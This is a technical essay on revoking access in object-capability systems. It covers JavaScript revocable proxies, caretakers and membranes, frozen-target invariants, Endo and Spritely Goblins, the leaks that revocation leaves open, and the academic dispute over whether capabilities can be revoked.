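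A handler can do the same for any target by returning a new function in place of each method:

```js
function makeCaretaker(target) {
  const handler = {
    get(_, name) {
      const value = target[name];
      if (typeof value !== "function") return value;
      return (...args) => target[name](...args);
    },
  };
  const { proxy, revoke } = Proxy.revocable(target, handler);
  return {
    proxy,
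    revoke() { target = null; revoke(); },
  };
}
```

When Bob reads `proxy.inc`, he now gets a small function that looks up Carol's `inc` each time it is called. To revoke his access, Alice's switch calls the built-in `revoke()`, which disables the proxy, and sets `target` to `null`, so any function Bob has already saved from the proxy throws a `TypeError` when called.

This handler intercepts only one way of getting a method. Bob can also call `Object.getOwnPropertyDescriptor(proxy, "inc")`. The handler has no trap for that operation, so the call returns the descriptor of Carol's property, which contains her original function.

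### Private fields

Classes in JavaScript can have private fields, whose names begin with `#` and which only code inside the class can use. They don't work through a proxy with an empty handler, even before revocation:

```js
class Counter {
  #count = 0;
  inc(n) { this.#count += n; return this.#count; }
}

const { proxy } = Proxy.revocable(new Counter(), {});
proxy.inc(1);   // TypeError
```

JavaScript finds `inc` on the target but calls it with `this` set to the proxy, which has no `#count`. MDN's *Proxy* explains that a proxy is a separate object without access to its target's private elements. None of the thirteen proxy operations in the standard reads or writes a private field, so a handler cannot supply one. Built-in objects such as `Map`, a table of keys and values, fail the same way because they keep their data in hidden slots.

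Before private fields existed, some programmers kept private data in a `WeakMap`, a table that uses objects as keys. Calling such code through a proxy can cause a failure that is harder to notice than an error. Rauschmayer, in *Aren't membranes incompatible with private data via WeakMaps?*, gives the example of a countdown that looks up its remaining count under `this`. When the method is called through a proxy, `this` is the proxy, so the lookup finds nothing. The method subtracts one from `undefined`, stores the resulting `NaN` ("not a number") under the proxy, and returns without an error, leaving the real count unchanged.

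The committee that maintains JavaScript accepted the conflict with private fields. In a 2020 mailing-list thread, *Why does a JavaScript class getter for a private field fail*, a contributor quotes committee member Allen Wirfs-Brock as saying that the alternative was insecure private fields. He thought the committee had chosen the lesser evil.

Programmers can avoid the problem by calling the method on the target instead of the proxy. The handler in `makeCaretaker` already does so, because `target[name](...args)` sets `this` to Carol. MDN suggests another wrapper, which stores the method and the target and substitutes the target whenever `this` is the proxy. It's meant for ordinary proxies, and copying it into a revocable one makes the saved-method leak worse. Bob can save the wrapper and call it with the revoked proxy as `this`. Comparing `this` with the stored proxy doesn't cause an error,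 so the wrapper runs the method on the real target.

The table shows what happens when Bob saves `proxy.inc`, Alice revokes his access, and he then runs `saved.call(proxy, 1)`, which calls the saved function with `this` set to the proxy.

| Where Carol keeps her count | Empty handler | MDN's wrapper | `makeCaretaker` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable in a closure | still works | still works | `TypeError` |
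| Ordinary property | `TypeError` | still works | `TypeError` |
| Private field | `TypeError` (never worked) | still works | `TypeError` |

### Frozen targets

Bob can still defeat `makeCaretaker` by writing to the proxy before Alice revokes it:

```js
let stolen;
proxy.inc = function () { stolen = this; };
```

The handler has no trap for setting a property, so JavaScript replaces the `inc` method on Carol herself. The next time anyone calls it, whether Alice directly or Bob through the proxy, `this` is Carol. The new function stores her in `stolen`, and Bob has a direct reference that Alice can't revoke.

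The usual protection is to freeze Carol. `Object.freeze(carol)` makes every property of an object permanent, so that nobody can change, add or remove one. The counter still works, because `count` is a variable and not a property. But `makeCaretaker` no longer does:

```js
const { proxy } = makeCaretaker(Object.freeze(makeCounter()));
proxy.inc(1);   // TypeError, although nobody has revoked anything
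```

The ECMAScript specification requires a proxy to report the target's own value for any property that is both non-writable (nobody can assign to it) and non-configurable (nobody can delete or redefine it). Every ordinary property of a frozen object is both. After the `get` trap returns, JavaScript compares the result with the target's value and throws an error if they differ. The handler returned a wrapper instead of Carol's function, so the check fails. If the proxy's target is Carol and Carol is frozen, the proxy can return only Carol's original `inc` function, which Bob can save and keep using.

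This rule is one of the language's invariants, which are guarantees that hold for every object. Van Cutsem explains in *frozen proxies* that a program that finds an object frozen can read one of its ordinary properties once and rely on that value from then on. No program could safely do this if proxies could appear frozen and still return different values. Breaking the rule does Alice no direct harm. In *Membranes, unmediated access to objects through Object.getPrototypeOf* (2012), Van Cutsem notes that a naive wrapper that ignores a similar check throws an error and leaks nothing.

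Libraries get round the invariants by giving the proxy a different target. JavaScript makes its checks against the object that the program passed to `Proxy.revocable`, and this need not be Carol. Van Cutsem and Miller call such a stand-in a dummy target, and others call it a shadow target. In `makeCaretaker`, one line changes:

```js
const standIn = Object.freeze(Object.create(null));
const { proxy, revoke } = Proxy.revocable(standIn, handler);
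```

The stand-in is an empty object with no `inc` property, so the rule doesn't apply and the handler may return its wrapper. The `get` trap still reads from Carol, through the variable `target`. Operations without a trap now go to the stand-in, which closes the other two holes. Getting the property descriptor for `inc` returns `undefined`, and replacing `inc` fails because the stand-in is frozen. Carol should stay frozen as well, in case Bob reaches her some other way.

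However, the proxy no longer looks much like Carol, because `"inc" in proxy` is false and listing its properties gives nothing. A more faithful imitation needs traps for those operations too. To report any of Carol's permanent properties as permanent, the handler must first copy them to the stand-in. If Carol is a function, the stand-in must be one too, because the standard makes a proxy callable only if its target is. This caretaker also wraps only Carol's methods, so any other object that Carol returns still reaches Bob directly, and preventing that requires a membrane.

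### Why revocation became part of the language

Caretakers were among the reasons for adding proxies to JavaScript, but they worked without a built-in `revoke` function. *Proxies* (Van Cutsem and Miller, 2010) describes the first design, in which a proxy referred only to its handler. If the proxy had a target, the handler kept the reference to it in an ordinary variable, which a caretaker could set to `null`, as in E.

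That design couldn't imitate frozen objects. When a program tried to freeze a proxy, the handler could either reject the attempt or supply a fixed set of properties. Supplying them turned the proxy into an ordinary frozen object that no longer used its handler. A caretaker therefore had to reject the attempt, or Alice would lose control of whatever Bob froze.

The 2012 design solved this by giving every proxy a target against which JavaScript could check the handler's results. The paper introduces its proxies with an example of a revocable reference involving Alice, Bob and Carol. But the link from proxy to target was now permanent, so although a caretaker could block Bob's requests, Carol stayed in memory as long as Bob kept the proxy.

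David Bruant, a contributor to the JavaScript mailing list, raised the problem in August 2012, after Colin Clark of the Inclusive Design Research Center in Toronto pointed it out to him. *On revoking access to the target of a proxy* (Bruant and Tobin-Hochstadt, 2012) discusses whether programmers could solve it themselves. Sam Tobin-Hochstadt suggested using a stand-in and emptying it on revocation. Bruant replied that a program can't delete permanent properties, so if one of them held a huge string, the string would stay in memory as long as Bob held the proxy. One of Bruant's own programs had recently crashed because a library held on to large files. He also cited a Firefox fix for leaky add-ons, which cut off references in much the same way and had saved a great deal of memory.

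Miller was surprised by the problem and agreed that it looked serious. He asked what arguments, other than added complexity, there were against letting a proxy drop its target. Van Cutsem named two, an extra check on every operation and the need for some care with operations already under way, but thought neither was a strong objection. Of the interfaces Bruant proposed, both he and Van Cutsem preferred a separate constructor that returned a proxy and its `revoke` function together.

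The language committee discussed the idea that September. According to Ecma TC39's *Ecma/TC39 Meeting* (2012), Van Cutsem's proposal allowed only a proxy's creator to revoke it, and kept ordinary proxies irrevocable because few programs would need revocation. Members disliked adding a second constructor and moved towards a function attached to `Proxy`.

Waldemar Horwat worried that revocation might let a frozen object "unfreeze" itself. Miller answered that it couldn't, because a program that checks whether a revoked proxy is frozen gets an error rather than a wrong answer. He thought it more important that any answer be correct than that the check always return one. Tobin-Hochstadt argued that revocation introduced no new behaviour, since a programmer could already write a handler that threw an error for every operation, and the only difference was that such a handler would use more memory.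 The committee decided that it wanted revocable proxies and left frozen objects for further discussion.

`Proxy.revocable` thus entered the language mainly to free memory, which helps explain why it does so little to stop capabilities from leaking. It disables one proxy and drops two references, but leaves the programmer to wrap methods. It also creates a separate `revoke` function for every proxy, which is inconvenient for a membrane with thousands of them. A later proposal, *mass proxy revocation*, would let a program attach one signal to many proxies and revoke them all at once.

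### Endo and Spritely Goblins

Hardened JavaScript is a restricted form of the language for running code that its users don't fully trust. Endo, an open-source project that maintains an implementation, lists Agoric and the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask among its users. They use it to isolate plugins and smart contracts. The `harden` function protects an object and its methods from changes, so Bob can't replace `inc` on a hardened Carol. `Proxy.revocable` can't usefully wrap a hardened target without a stand-in.

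According to Endo's documentation, references to hardened objects are capabilities, and programmers write any further policy they want in ordinary code. Closures are enough for a caretaker. For larger programs, Endo provides `defineExoClassKit`, a function that makes several objects, called facets, with shared state. E's caretaker has the same structure. One facet can forward calls to Carol, and another can clear the reference to her that they share.

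Programmers still have to decide what revocation should cover. In *The revocable contract pattern*, Mercan explains that shutting down an Agoric contract disables the functions that handle offers, but anyone who still holds a reference to the contract can call its other methods. The pattern lets the contract's creator revoke those methods explicitly.

Goblins, a system for programming with objects spread across a network, is closer to E. Spritely Institute's *The Heart of Spritely* presents each object as a procedure that receives a whole message, usually a method name followed by arguments. Programs call a nearby object with `$` and a distant one with `<-`. Bob can't take a method out of such an object, so he has no method to save. The paper's basic pieces are enough to build a caretaker:

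```scheme
(define (^forwarder bcom slot)
  (lambda args
    (apply $ ($ slot 'get) args)))

(define (^revoker bcom slot)
  (lambda ()
    ($ slot 'set #f)))

(define slot (spawn ^cell carol))
(define carol2 (spawn ^forwarder slot))
(define carol2-revoker (spawn ^revoker slot))
```

The first two definitions describe kinds of object, and `spawn` creates an object of a given kind. Goblins gives each new object a capability, `bcom`, for changing its own behaviour, but neither of these objects needs it. The cell `slot` is an object that stores one value, and it serves the same purpose as the shared variable `target` in E. When Bob runs `($ carol2 'inc 3)`, the forwarder gets Carol from the cell and passes the message on. After Alice runs `($ carol2-revoker)`, the cell contains `#f`, Scheme's value for false, and the same call fails. Alice must keep the cell away from Bob, because he could use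 its `get` method to obtain Carol directly.

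## What revocation stops and what it leaves in place

A revoke switch stops every later call through one forwarder. It does nothing about other routes to the target, or about what has already come out of it. Suppose Alice has a mail account, an object with three methods: `read()` returns the text of her unread messages, `send(message)` sends one, and `folder(name)` returns an object for one of her folders. She wants Bob to sort her mail for a few weeks. Using the E caretaker, she writes:

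```
def [mail2, mail2Rvkr] := caretakerMaker.make(mail)
bob.sortMail(mail2)
```

The account, `mail`, is the target here and takes Carol's place.

### Calls through the forwarder

Once Alice calls `mail2Rvkr.revoke()`, Bob can no longer use `mail2` to read mail, send it or open a folder. If he has passed `mail2` to Ted, Ted's calls fail too, and so do those of anyone who got it from Ted. Alice doesn't need to know who these holders are. If Ted put his own caretaker in front of `mail2` before passing it on, calls through that caretaker also fail when they reach `mail2`.

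Bob gets no notice. He still has his reference to `mail2`, and finds out that it is dead when he next uses it.

The switch covers all three methods at once, so Alice can't use it to stop Bob from sending mail while still letting him read it. If she wants that option, she has to set it up in advance. *Robust Composition*, Miller's doctoral thesis, mentions filtering forwarders, which let only certain messages through. Alice could give Bob one that passes on only `read` and another that passes on only `send`, each behind its own caretaker.

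### A folder that the account returned

While his access lasts, Bob opens a folder and keeps it:

```
def invoices := mail2.folder("invoices")
```

The caretaker passes the request to the account, the account returns a folder object, and the caretaker hands that object to Bob unchanged. Bob now has a direct reference to the folder. After Alice revokes `mail2`, he can't open any more folders, but `invoices.read()` still works and will include invoices that arrive later.

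Miller and Shapiro say in a footnote that their caretaker depends on Alice assuming that Carol will not give her clients direct access to herself. A folder is only part of the account, so Bob's gain is limited so far. But if each folder has a method that returns its account, Bob can call `invoices.account()` and reach the whole account, even after revocation. The JavaScript method that Bob saves before Alice revokes his access is the same kind of leak.

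If Alice can read the account's code, she can check the assumption by looking at what every method returns, and then at what the methods of those objects return. She could also write the forwarder by hand, so that its `folder` method wraps each folder in a caretaker before returning it. But she would have to do this for every method that returns an object, and check again whenever somebody changes the account.

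### A callback that Bob left behind

References can also travel from Bob to the account, as arguments. Suppose `read` optionally accepts a listener, an object for the account to call whenever new mail arrives:

```
mail2.read(bobListener)
```

The caretaker passes the listener to the account, which stores it and from then on calls `bobListener.newMail(text)` directly. These calls don't go through `mail2`, so the switch has no effect on them. After revocation, Bob can't ask for Alice's mail, but the account keeps sending it to him.

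Programmers use listeners widely. In one of Miller's examples, an object holds a bank account's balance and reports each change to two listeners, a spreadsheet and a finance application. The finance application starts trading when the balance falls too low. His sample code has a method for adding a listener but none for removing one. If the finance application had subscribed through a caretaker, it would still receive balances and trade on them after the caretaker was revoked.

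A method for removing listeners would help Alice only if she could tell which ones were Bob's. It would not help an honest Bob who wanted to unsubscribe after losing his access, because his request would have to go through the revoked forwarder.

The leak is worse if the account passes objects to the listener instead of text. For example, if each new message arrives as an object with a `reply` method, Bob gets another way to send mail from Alice's account every time somebody writes to her.

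### Membranes

A membrane closes both leaks. It starts as a caretaker around the account and wraps every reference that passes through it, in either direction, in another caretaker. All these caretakers check one shared variable. When Bob asks for the invoices folder, he gets a caretaker for the folder. When he passes in his listener, the account gets a caretaker for the listener, and if the account later sends a message object through that caretaker, the membrane wraps the object too. Alice can revoke all of this access at once by setting the shared variable to false. Bob then can't use the folder, and the account can't reach the listener, even if both of them try to stay connected, so Alice no longer has to rely on how the account behaves. Miller's version takes fewer than thirty lines of E, though he describes it as not yet efficient enough for practical use.

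Cutting off one listener can interfere with notifications to the others. In Miller's membrane, a call through a disabled caretaker throws an error, and Miller warns in his discussion of listeners that an error in one can prevent the others from being notified. If Alice's account notifies its listeners in a simple loop, the error from Bob's cut-off listener could end the loop before it reaches hers. The account should therefore catch such errors and continue.

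### Access from someone else

Dan shares the account with Alice and has his own direct reference to it, a copy of which he gave Bob last year. When Alice revokes `mail2`, Bob switches to Dan's reference and notices little difference. A membrane around Alice's grant would not help, because Dan's reference never passed through it.

Whether this is a fault depends on Alice's aim. Redell designed his family tree to leave such access alone, but Alice may want to end all of Bob's access. Cramer and Casini's *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* discusses a classification by Hagström and colleagues that separates these two aims. A weak revocation leaves other people's grants in place, while a strong one overrides those that depend on the person revoking.

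A caretaker provides only weak revocation. If Dan's own access is a forwarder that Alice gave him, she can get the effect of strong revocation by revoking that forwarder too, but Dan then loses access along with Bob.

Alice can't take Dan's reference away from Bob, because only the holder of a capability can remove it. Miller and Shapiro suggest she set terms of entry instead, as a host might ask guests to leave their phones at the door.

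In their example, a customer wants to use a calculator program from a manufacturer she doesn't trust. The manufacturer sends her the program in a form she can run but not inspect, and she creates the running calculator herself. It starts with only the references she gives it. Alice could ask for Bob's program on the same terms and start a new Bob whose only route to her mail is `mail2`. She and Bob's owner would both have to trust the platform to load the program correctly. If Bob is a service on his owner's machine, Alice can't see what other references he holds.

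### Mail already read

Bob has read four hundred messages and kept the text. Alice's switch can't make him forget it.

A membrane can't take back data that Bob has already copied. Miller and Shapiro distinguish capabilities from data such as numbers and text, and describe access to data as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". A program can have any number it can work out, even somebody's private key. Miller's membrane therefore checks each value and lets data through unwrapped. Wrapping it would achieve nothing, because Bob could copy the text while the wrapper still worked.

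Old mail can also give Bob access to other things, because a message may contain a password or a web link that opens a document for anyone who has it. To end that access, Alice has to work out which messages Bob saw, then change the passwords and cancel the links in them. If her forwarder logged the calls it passed on, she can check the log.

A program with access to a whole mailbox can copy all of it in the first minute, and revoking its access then protects only mail that arrives later. Alice can limit the damage in advance by giving Bob a forwarder that shows him only the sender and subject of each message, which may be enough for sorting.

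### Mail already sent and jobs already started

Revocation cannot undo earlier uses of a capability, as Redell says of his own design. If Bob orders five hundred chairs in Alice's name and she then revokes his access, the supplier still has the order. Alice can ask the supplier to cancel it, but that is a new request, and the supplier may refuse.

Some earlier calls have effects that are still to come. Suppose `send` accepts a delivery time, and on Monday Bob schedules a message for Friday. The forwarder did its part on Monday, and the account now holds the message. On Friday the account sends it without any further call from Bob, so neither a caretaker nor a membrane has anything to block. (A call that is still running when Alice uses the switch raises separate questions of timing.)

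Alice has a better chance of stopping Bob's scheduled message than she had with the chairs, because the message is still in her account. If the account lets her list scheduled messages and shows which ones came from Bob, she can delete his. She could also write a forwarder that remembers the jobs it has passed on and have the switch cancel them all. Or the forwarder could keep Bob's message until Friday and check the switch before passing it on.

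Bob may also have used the account to get more access. For example, he could have written to Dan in Alice's name and asked him to give Bob a reference to the account. If Dan agreed, Bob has a second route to the account that revoking `mail2` doesn't close.

### Asking again

Suppose Alice has an assistant program that makes a new caretaker for any member of her team who asks for access to the account. She revokes `mail2` on Monday. On Tuesday Bob asks the assistant for access and gets a new forwarder with a new switch. Using a membrane on Monday would not have prevented this, because a membrane's switch covers only references that passed through it.

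Alice has to end the old grant and also prevent a new one. *Secure Abstraction with Code Capabilities* (2012) describes a system where an administrator can easily prevent new grants without ending old ones. Changing the permissions on a directory stops users from obtaining capabilities there, but the capabilities they already have remain valid.

With Redell's directories, the owner can reduce the privileges for a key to nothing in one operation. The directory then revokes every capability it has handed out for that key and removes the key's entry from its list, so the next request with that key fails. Bob may still have another key that works.

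Cramer and Casini also distinguish resilient from non-resilient revocation. A non-resilient revocation deletes a grant, but anyone with the right to issue that grant can issue it again. A resilient revocation records a prohibition that overrides later grants until somebody lifts it. A caretaker has no equivalent of resilient revocation because it has no information about other grants.

To bar Bob permanently, Alice needs a check on the caller's identity that every route to the account passes through. *Send* (2026), an operating-system kernel design, leaves revocation to "gating objects" that programmers write themselves. These objects check the caller's identity before forwarding a message, so one could refuse Bob whichever reference he used. But if Ted still has access and makes calls for Bob, the gating object will identify the caller as Ted and forward them.

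### Who holds the switch

Alice can revoke Bob's access only while she still has `mail2Rvkr`, which is itself a capability. If her program overwrites the variable, or restarts without having saved it, she can't look the revoker up by name or make another one for the same forwarder. `mail2` keeps working, and she can no longer turn it off. To cut Bob off, she then has to act on the account itself. She could move her mail to a new account object and give new references to everyone except Bob, if she knows who they all are.

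The switch may also be out of reach, for example on another machine. Miller suggests a dead man's switch, which turns the forwarder off when it loses contact with Alice. In the mailing-list thread *Delegation technologies* (2026), Matt Rice used this idea to argue that revocation can be a form of sharing, because reliable revocation is difficult when Alice is sometimes out of contact.

Alice might share the switch with a deputy so that somebody can act while she is away. Either of them can then cut Bob off without asking the other. If the deputy does so by mistake, taking the switch back won't restore Bob's access. Cramer and Casini describe the same problem in systems that keep a record of permissions. In their example, a user with the power to revoke other people's grants deletes one, and an administrator later decides this user can't be trusted and takes the power away. The person who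 lost access doesn't regain it until somebody issues a new grant. Cramer and Casini propose recording such revocations as prohibitions, which can lapse when the person who issued them loses the power to do so.

If a one-way revoker leaks, whoever gets it can only end Bob's access early. In his thesis, Miller replaces the revoker with a gate that has two methods, `disable` and `enable`. If Bob gets the gate, he can turn his access back on whenever Alice turns it off.

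Alice could accidentally give Bob the gate along with the forwarder. Miller's `makeCaretaker` function returns both in a list, and she might pass him the whole list instead of its first element. She can reduce the risk by using a one-way revoker wherever she doesn't need to restore access.

### One forwarder each, or one for everybody

If Alice gives `mail2` to both Bob and Dan, she has only one switch to manage, but she can't cut off one of them without the other. She also can't tell from the forwarder which of them is misusing the account, because E's caretaker receives the method name and arguments but not the caller's identity.

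A gating object of the kind described in *Send* could distinguish Bob from other callers and refuse only him, but it would duplicate the system's own protection machinery, as Redell objected.

If Alice gives each holder a separate forwarder, she can revoke Bob's access without affecting anyone else's. But she has to keep every switch and remember whose access it controls. Redell's professor avoided this by revoking the whole class's access together.

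Alice can have both kinds of control if she puts one caretaker in front of another:

```
def [team, teamRvkr] := caretakerMaker.make(mail)
def [forBob, bobRvkr] := caretakerMaker.make(team)
def [forDan, danRvkr] := caretakerMaker.make(team)
```

Bob gets `forBob` and Dan gets `forDan`. Calling `bobRvkr.revoke()` stops only Bob and those who got access from him, while `teamRvkr.revoke()` stops everyone. If Alice loses `bobRvkr`, she can still stop Bob by calling `teamRvkr.revoke()` and then give Dan access again. Each call now passes through two forwarders.

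*Secure Abstraction with Code Capabilities* offers a similar choice without forwarders. Each object has a version number, and a capability is valid only for the version it names. Raising the number invalidates every capability for the object at once. Revoking access for only some users requires a separate number for each group. Only the object's provider can raise a number, so a service that has passed access on must ask the provider to revoke it. Bob, by contrast, can put a caretaker in front of `forBob` and revoke Ted's access without asking Alice.

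Alice can also make a new forwarder for each period of use. Terse Systems' *Managing Capabilities* suggests tying a capability to a user's session, so it stops working when the user logs out or the session times out.

A grantor has to decide whether to make a capability revocable when she grants it, before she has any reason to revoke it. Redell accepts this as a valid complaint about his design. He advises grantors to make a capability revocable whenever they have any doubt about the recipient, because incomplete trust is often based on incomplete knowledge and may change.

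### When Ted has done nothing wrong

Bob has passed `mail2` to Ted, who prepares Alice's tax return and needs her invoices. Bob then moves to another job and Alice revokes his access. Ted's next call fails halfway through the return. Ted has done nothing wrong, and Alice may not know he exists, in which case she can't warn him or give him a replacement.

Cramer and Casini argue that whether Ted should keep his access depends on why Bob is losing his. It makes sense to keep the permissions an employee gave to others if he is only changing posts, but to delete those permissions too if he has abused his rights. They call the first kind of revocation local and the second global. Alice's switch always revokes globally, because Ted's calls go through the forwarder she is turning off.

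Systems that support local revocation record who granted what to whom. When Alice revokes Bob's access, the system can replace his grant to Ted with a direct one from Alice. A capability system normally has no such record, so Alice has to arrange in advance for Ted to keep his access. She could ask Bob to send Ted to her for a separate forwarder, or she could give Bob an object that makes a new forwarder for each person he wants to share with and sends her the switch that turns it off.

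Both arrangements depend on Bob's honesty. If he passes on `mail2` itself, as he still can, Ted will lose access when Bob does. A dishonest Bob could also ask for a forwarder "for Ted" and keep it for himself. If Alice revokes Bob's access because he has abused it, she should therefore also revoke any forwarder he requested for someone else, and give honest holders new ones once she knows who they are.

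The table shows what happens in each case after Alice uses the switch, first with a simple caretaker and then with a membrane.

| What Bob or Ted has | Caretaker | Membrane | What else Alice can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mail2`, held by Bob | Fails | Fails | Nothing more needed |
| `mail2`, passed on to Ted | Fails | Fails | Give Ted his own forwarder if he should keep access |
| A folder that the account returned | Still works | Fails | Wrap folders by hand |
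| A listener stored in the account | Still receives new mail | Receives nothing | Remove the listener from the account |
| A reference from Dan | Still works | Still works | Ask Dan to revoke it, if he can, or set terms of entry beforehand |
| The text of mail already read | Bob keeps it | Bob keeps it | Change any passwords and links in it; show him less in the first place |
| Mail already sent | Stays sent | Stays sent | Write to the recipient |
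| Mail scheduled for later | Goes out | Goes out | Delete it from the account in time, or have the forwarder hold it |
| A new forwarder that Bob gets by asking again | Works | Works | Revoke it and stop further grants |

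## The dispute over whether capabilities can be revoked

People still disagreed after Redell's thesis about whether a capability system can take access back. In 2001 Ajay Chander, Drew Dean and John Mitchell compared several forms of access control and wrote that where capabilities are unforgeable references, "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Two years later Miller and colleagues called this belief the Irrevocability Myth and set out to refute it.

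### The argument and the reply

As Miller and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument runs:

1. Once Bob holds a capability, only Bob can remove it from his possession.
2. A capability for Carol is enough to use Carol, and nobody checks anything else.
3. Therefore, once Alice has given Bob access to Carol, she cannot withdraw it.

They accept the first two steps. The conclusion follows if Bob holds a direct reference to Carol. But to cover every grant, the argument must also assume that Alice can give Bob access to Carol only by giving him a capability for Carol, and a forwarder makes that assumption false.

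Their version has two objects, a forwarding facet F and a revoking facet R:

```
Bob ---> F ---> R ---> Carol
                ^
                |
              Alice
```

Alice gives Bob a reference to F and keeps R. When she tells R to stop, R drops its pointer to Carol, and Bob's messages no longer reach her. Bob still has F, nobody can take it from him, and he needs nothing more to send it messages, so the first two steps of the argument remain true of F. Miller likewise told Karp in 2026 that by using a caretaker, Alice gives Bob revocable access to Carol and irrevocable access to the caretaker.

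Miller and Shapiro attribute the disagreement to the difference between permission and authority. They say Chander and colleagues analysed only permission. Bob had permission to use the forwarder, but never to use Carol directly. He keeps that permission when Alice uses her switch, so a list of permissions doesn't change. Miller and Shapiro add that, as far as they know, nobody who called revocation impossible had identified a flaw in Redell's reasoning.

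The two sides also use "revoke" differently. One sense is taking the capability itself away from Bob, which Miller and colleagues agree Alice can't do. The other is ending Bob's access to Carol, which is presumably what Alice cares about, and she can do that wherever she can build a forwarder.

### What Chander and colleagues modelled

Chander and colleagues did not regard every kind of capability as irrevocable. Kissel, in *Access Controls and Trust Management*, a set of slides on their work, gives their formal definitions. One model treats capabilities as the rows of a table. For each subject *s* (a user or program), C(*s*) is the set of pairs (*o*, *r*) of an object and a right that *s* may exercise on it. The model has an operation for revocation:

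Revoke(*s*, *o*, *r*): C(*s*) becomes C(*s*) − {(*o*, *r*)}

Someone other than Bob can therefore delete an entry from Bob's row, and the first step of the argument fails. Yet in their comparison, Miller and colleagues list the capabilities-as-rows model among those where the irrevocability claim is true. The table itself doesn't specify who may edit it, but they observe that in real capability systems each program manages its own row, and on that assumption only Bob could delete the entry.

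Chander and colleagues were also concerned with what happens to Ted. Deleting an entry from Bob's row leaves Ted's row unchanged, and Kissel calls this difficulty with cascading revocation a major drawback of both rows and access control lists. Chander and colleagues instead favoured trust management, which requires each request to come with credentials that prove the requester's right. Ted would have to show that Carol's own list names Alice, that Alice delegated to Bob, and that Bob delegated to Ted. If Alice withdraws her delegation to Bob, Ted can no longer complete the proof.

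A forwarder also cuts Ted off, since Bob can give him only a reference to F. But their comparison left out the object-capability model, in which Alice could have built a forwarder. Their remaining model, which they called capabilities as bit strings, tickets or references, lets any subject pass a capability to any other, and Miller and colleagues say this model describes keys.

### Where the claim is true

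In the keys model, people carry keys and resources sit behind locked doors. The model treats people and doors as different kinds of thing, so a door can't hold a key and open a second door for somebody.

A forwarder has to play both parts. Bob uses it as he would use a resource, and it uses Carol as a holder would. Alice can't build one out of doors and keys, so nothing can stand between Bob and Carol, and Miller and colleagues accept that within this model the claim is true. She could still have the lock changed, but that would shut out everyone else with a key. (Redell's owner had the same trouble when the system gave Carol a new identifier.)

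Some writers, including Li Gong in 1989, described all capabilities as just bit strings, which can spread without the system detecting it. Miller and colleagues answer that this describes only password capability systems, such as Amoeba, where knowing the right number is enough to use a capability. In most other capability systems, the kernel or the language runtime keeps capabilities separate from data.

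Bit strings have since become common, because programs on different machines can only exchange bits. A bearer token is a string that gives access to whoever presents it. A signed certificate states who may do what, and the service that receives it checks the signature. Miller and colleagues use SPKI, a standard for such certificates, as their real example of the keys model. But they mark the irrevocability claim as false for SPKI, because nothing prevents someone from building a service that both accepts certificates and holds them. They had not heard of anyone doing this and were unsure whether it could be practical, so their support for calling the claim false is weak.

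A forwarder that works over a network is a service that someone has to keep running. Suppose Alice holds a certificate for Carol, a storage service, and wants to share her access with Bob. The simplest way is to sign a second certificate that names him. Bob presents it to Carol, which checks the signatures, and Alice's computer can be off. To use a forwarder instead, Alice runs a service of her own and gives Bob a token for it. Each time Bob makes a request, her service checks that she hasn't revoked his access, presents her certificate to Carol and sends the answer back. If the service crashes, Bob loses access even though nobody has revoked it. Inside a single program, the language runtime keeps the forwarder available for as long as anything refers to it, so the programmer hardly has to think about it.

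Alice may not need a forwarder, because Carol is also a running service and can refuse a certificate. Karp prefers this method. He says a caretaker is the only way to revoke access in a program built from object references, but with certificates Alice can also tell Carol to stop honouring the one she gave Bob. The same works for opaque tokens, which are strings with no readable content, if holders delegate by exchanging a token for a new one at a central point. His everyday examples are a car key, which the owner takes back from the valet, and an employee's badge, which the company can disable without getting it back because the door checks a record.

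This solution denies the second step of the argument. Bob's certificate is no longer enough, since Carol also checks whether anyone has cancelled it. Carol has to keep a record of cancellations and know whose instructions to accept. Karp insists that she also refuse every delegation derived from the cancelled one, because otherwise Bob could keep his access through a "sock puppet", a second identity to which he had delegated. A certificate contains its whole chain of delegations, so Carol can find Bob's name in the one Ted presents. For opaque tokens, the exchange point keeps the chain in a table.

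Both remedies fail when no running program guards the resource. Allen (2026) describes "cryptographic capabilities", under development at Blockchain Commons, which give access to an encrypted object that can be stored anywhere, including on a computer that is never online. They support delegation and weaker grants, but Allen acknowledges that revocation is limited. If Bob has a copy of the object and the means to decrypt it, he can do so without contacting a server, so neither Alice nor anyone else can refuse him access. In this case, Chander and colleagues' claim holds almost as they wrote it.

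### Listing who can reach Carol

Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert raised a different objection in 1984. A security officer investigating an incident has to find out who has access to the compromised object, which is difficult in a capability system. *Improving security and performance for capability systems* (Karger 1988) explains that the officer can find which objects a user can access by reading that user's list of capabilities, but has to search every user's list to find who can access a particular object. Access control lists make the second search easy and the first one hard. In Karger's view, people need to know who can use an object much more often, which is why most commercial systems had adopted access control lists.

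Karger's remedy was to give each object an access control list as well. The first time a program uses a capability, the kernel checks the object's list for the current user's name and refuses to load the capability if the name is missing. In his example, user V writes a program that calculates missile trajectories, and user U runs it on secret data. The program hides a copy of U's capability for the data in a file, and V later runs the program and retrieves the copy. V cannot use the copy, because the list for the data does not include V. The officer can read the same list to see who has access. Removing a user from the list also revokes that user's access, provided the kernel discards the results of earlier checks, so Karger did not need Redell's indirection.

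Miller and Shapiro reply that the list would mislead the officer even if nobody were malicious or careless. Suppose Alice follows good practice and gives Bob a forwarder to Carol instead of direct access. The list of those permitted to use Carol then includes the forwarder or its owner but not Bob, although he can do anything to Carol that the forwarder allows.

In Karger's 1988 design, whether a forwarder hides Bob depends on whose process it runs in, because the kernel checks the name of that process's user. If Bob calls the forwarder from his own process, the kernel looks for Bob's name on Carol's list when the forwarder tries to use Carol. To make the forwarder work, Alice would have to add Bob to the list, where the officer would see him. If the forwarder runs in one of Alice's processes and Bob sends it messages, the kernel finds Alice's name and Bob stays hidden. Miller and Shapiro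 are right about this second arrangement, which they also suggest for building a forwarder under Unix.

Their reply shows that the officer's question can't be answered from a list of permissions, but it doesn't offer another method. The officer could trace references backwards from Carol, first to the objects that refer to her, then to the objects that refer to those, and so on. The result would include everyone who might reach Carol, which in a well-connected system could be nearly everyone. To narrow it, the officer would have to know what each object along the way does, for example that one of them is a caretaker that Alice has already switched off.

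Access control lists have a similar gap, since they don't show that Alice has sent Bob the text of a file. Karp (2025) argues that people delegate every time they run a program, since the program acts in their name, but an ordinary list records only the person. He adds that when someone shares access by editing the list, the log generally shows who made the change but not who asked for it. The officer's list was therefore never complete, but it does show the grants that people made in the normal way. It omits those grants when people make them through forwarders.

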